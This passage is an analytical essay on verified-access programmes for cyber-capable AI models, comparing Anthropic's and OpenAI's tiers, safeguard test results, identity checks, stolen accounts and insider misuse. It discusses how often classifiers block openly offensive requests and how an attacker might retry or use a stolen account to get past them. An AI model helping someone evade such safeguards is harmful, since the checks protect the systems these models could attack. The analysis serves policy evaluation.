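According to ETV Bharat, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, which the article treats as the result for Specialized Access. This is close to 34 out of 50 (68%), but 67.6% of 50 attempts would be 33.8 successes, so the figure must come from a different number of attempts or a different way of scoring.

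Defense Access isn't meant to permit operations of this kind, so the safeguards should have blocked all four successful attempts. The success rate was 8%, far below the 68% without safeguards. With only 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%, and the range should be wider still because the attempts repeat the same ten challenges. All four successes could have come from one challenge, which would suggest a single gap in the safeguards. Successes on four different challenges would suggest a broader weakness.

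If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, someone with Defense Access who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 57% of the time. But they would also hit about 11 or 12 blocks for every success, on an account tied to a verified identity. Anthropic requires human review of automated safety flags in the programme by default, so it would have a good chance of noticing these attempts. An attacker on an anonymous account could leave after the first few blocks and start again elsewhere.

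The Red Team result means that professional testers should rarely be interrupted on this kind of work. It also means that, in this test, the classifiers gave no measurable protection against a dishonest member of an approved team. At that level of access, safety depends mainly on the checks before approval and on what reviewers notice afterwards.

The test doesn't measure how well Anthropic vets applicants, or how often Defense Access still blocks ordinary defensive work that it should allow. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that each lab's CyScenarioBench scores are based on different tasks, so other companies' results don't offer a good comparison. Anthropic says the results give it confidence to share advanced abilities more widely. The results do support the narrower claim that the settings work roughly as intended when someone openly asks for an attack.

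### OpenAI's argument for wide access

OpenAI announced its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026. Machine Herald's *OpenAI Introduces Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) reports that it came with $10 million in API grants and GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk.

In April, OpenAI added tiers in which stronger verification unlocked more capable tools. The highest tier included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations at the time.

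OpenAI could approve more people because it automated part of the check. Users submitted a photo of a government ID, which the identity company Persona processed, according to Rosa Del Mar's *Cyber-Specialized Model Variant And Policy Tuning* (2026). *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders* summarises OpenAI's reasoning that objective identity checks would let it reach thousands of people without arbitrary gatekeeping.

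An ID check is fairly objective, but it establishes only a person's name, not whether they work in security or have permission to test a system. Its main benefit is that a person who loses access can't easily return under another name.

OpenAI expanded the programme again in August, with two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that attackers will increasingly use AI at unprecedented speed and scale, so trusted defenders everywhere need strong models before that happens. In one example from the post, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and reported them to Google, which fixed the vulnerability.

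Daybreak Blue removed the outside classifiers from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's own training still made it refuse many requests. OpenAI measured this with requests for advanced offensive work:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

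These figures show that a provider can't always loosen its limits by switching off a classifier. OpenAI had to train another model to remove most of the refusals, and then had to control who could use that model. Blue may still be useful for other tasks, because the test consists of work that OpenAI intends for Red.

The programme has since become stricter for individuals. In August, OpenAI offered both tiers to approved individuals and organisations. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, although a few may have Red as an exception. Blue reduces refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red. Organisations with Red need another approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

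Anthropic, by contrast, started with much narrower access and has widened it, so an independent researcher can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work. The two companies now have fairly similar rules, under which individuals may get help with defence but normally only organisations can apply for offensive tools. OpenAI seems to have found it harder to act on its argument for wide access as its models became more dangerous.

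OpenAI also lets approved users use their access only in the approved workspace or project, where they must turn on reduced refusals, which are off by default. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from a network address on an approved list. These limits can prevent someone from gaining this access with only a stolen password, and they keep an employee's ordinary work under the standard rules.

### Customers the government approves

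In June 2026, the US government temporarily decided who could use some of the strongest models, including Mythos 5 during the Fable 5 suspension. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI limited its latest release to customers approved by the Trump administration during a cybersecurity review. OpenAI complied but objected to it as a lasting arrangement.

The government can contribute information that companies don't have. An intelligence agency might know that an ordinary-looking security firm is a front for a foreign service, which a check of business registrations would probably miss. But if officials approve customers one by one, they gain power over which firms can buy an important product. A firm that has criticised the government might reasonably wonder whether the criticism affected its application, especially if nobody publishes the criteria.

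Anthropic keeps a smaller version of the arrangement in Specialized Access, where it reviews every new applicant with the US government. Joint review is easier to defend here because the tier covers few organisations and the systems they test could endanger many people. Existing Glasswing members join the tier without new approval for the models they already use. A European power company that isn't a member would depend partly on a foreign government for permission to use the models on its own grid. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including outside the United States.

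### Similar programmes in biology

Both companies have biology programmes too. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers less restricted services to selected institutions that already have agreements with the company. When choosing institutions, OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards hinder some researchers doing beneficial work.

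Anthropic had a more obvious need for such a programme. Forkast reported in August that professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for research or drug development, even with the improved classifier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* then announced a biology access programme developed with the US government. A blog post on bubbles.town calls it the Life Sciences Verification Program and says it runs alongside the cyber programme and gives access to Mythos 5.1.

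Institutional checks probably suit biology better than cybersecurity. Most people who need detailed help with dangerous viruses work in a laboratory with a safety officer, for an employer who can vouch for them. Many good security researchers work alone and have only a record of published discoveries to vouch for them. OpenAI would exclude far more legitimate users if it applied its institutional requirement to its cyber programme.

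### People without the right papers

Independent researchers can get Defense Access, but they can't apply for the tier that permits exploit development. This is a loss for bug bounty hunters, whom companies pay to report flaws and who sometimes need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. They can join an approved firm, but they then give up the independence that makes some of their work useful.

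When foreign researchers seek access, Anthropic considers their organisation's legal environment and the risks that someone could divert the model's abilities or that a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic can ban accounts that try to connect from unsupported locations.

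This caution is reasonable because an honest company may be unable to refuse an order from its own government. But judging people by their country has the same problem as judging requests by their wording. Most members of the group are innocent, but they are restricted because of the few who aren't. A provider could reduce this harm by letting people appeal with stronger evidence. Anthropic lets applicants try again after seven days, which helps someone who forgot a document more than someone excluded because of where they live.

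Providers can also help people without giving them direct control of a model. Anthropic now offers open-source projects regular free scans by its strongest models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a similar service for companies and $35 million in credits for open-source security. A scan gives maintainers a list of flaws, which may be all they need, but it is much less useful to a researcher who wants to test an unusual idea about someone else's software.

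### What users give up in privacy

LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the programme as a trade in which security professionals accept closer surveillance in return for models without filters. Individuals may have to provide a passport and a live selfie. Anthropic also requires participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse.

Retaining that data is a safeguard, but it also creates a new risk because the data can be very sensitive. A penetration tester's conversations may list unfixed weaknesses in a client's network, which anyone who stole the conversations could use to break in. The most careful clients may forbid their testers to store such material with another company.

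Anthropic makes an exception for organisations that already have permission to use its strongest models without data retention. For others, it plans Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would store the data on infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic says this would give customers complete privacy while still preventing misuse, but it hasn't yet made the system generally available. Outsiders will need to know who can read the stored conversations after an automated system flags them, because the programme normally relies on human reviewers at that point.

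Anyone who objects to the terms of verified access can keep using the ordinary models under the default rules. That may be a fair choice for a hobbyist, but it is less fair for professionals whose competitors have accepted the terms.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

Verified accounts attract thieves because they come with looser limits. Suppose a provider approves 1,000 organisations with 75 users each, and one account in 1,000 is stolen each year. That would be 75 stolen accounts a year, compared with 7.5 if the provider approved only 100 such organisations. Approving more users therefore increases the risk of theft, even if the provider vets everyone perfectly.

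Good security can make each theft less useful. Anthropic requires participants to replace API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for at most a week. In the ShinyHunters case, attackers used a stolen key for about three weeks. From 15 December, Defense Access also requires a login method that a fake website can't copy and no longer allows long-lived keys. OpenAI began requiring physical security keys for individual Daybreak accounts in September.

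These measures don't stop an approved employee who misuses her own access. For Red Team Access, Anthropic requires background checks and limits users to the team named in the application, and investigators can examine the retained data. But her requests would look like her normal work, and tests on CyScenarioBench suggest that the classifiers would rarely interrupt her.

A provider could reduce this risk by asking for a list of authorised systems before each test and preventing the agent from contacting any others. OpenAI already advises customers to define such limits and enforce them with permission settings. Since customers choose the settings, this protects better against an agent that exceeds those limits than against a dishonest administrator. An independent record of what the system's owner agreed to would be a stronger safeguard, though it would add paperwork to every job.

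### Companies that decide whom to trust

Anthropic says it may review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI says that a contract or purchase doesn't guarantee access, and it considers how far an applicant could strengthen the wider security community. These considerations are reasonable, but they leave much more room for judgement than an ID check does.

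Restricted access also makes the companies' own claims harder to test. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier argued that Anthropic had given the public very little information for evaluating its decision to restrict Mythos. He pointed out, for example, that nobody outside the company knew how often the model wrongly described code as vulnerable. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, as saying that the lack of even a limited release for independent evaluation "obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims".

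Their criticism concerned the early, very narrow release, and it has lost some force now that many more organisations can apply. It still applies to the looser tiers, because a researcher who wants to show that the safeguards are weak needs approval from the company that made them. Both companies could address this by reserving places for independent evaluators and letting an outside body choose them. They could also publish how many applicants they reject and why.

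### Models that need no permission

Restrictions on hosted models don't affect people who can download a comparable model. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* reports that Anthropic expected similar abilities to become widely available within six to 12 months, including to malicious users. If that is right, verified access gives defenders only a temporary advantage.

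A head start can be valuable if defenders use it to repair software that attackers will later examine. But each week a defender waits for approval shortens that head start, which supports OpenAI's argument for wide access. A two-week review delay would matter little under a permanent restriction, but it uses up about 8% of a six-month head start.

The programmes could still be useful despite downloadable models, because the providers keep releasing stronger models and could apply the restrictions to those. They would need to relax the limits on older abilities as these became common. Otherwise, passport checks would mainly inconvenience the people willing to complete them, since others could do the same work with a downloaded model. Anthropic has already relaxed one such limit, by allowing every Fable 5.1 user to search source code for vulnerabilities.
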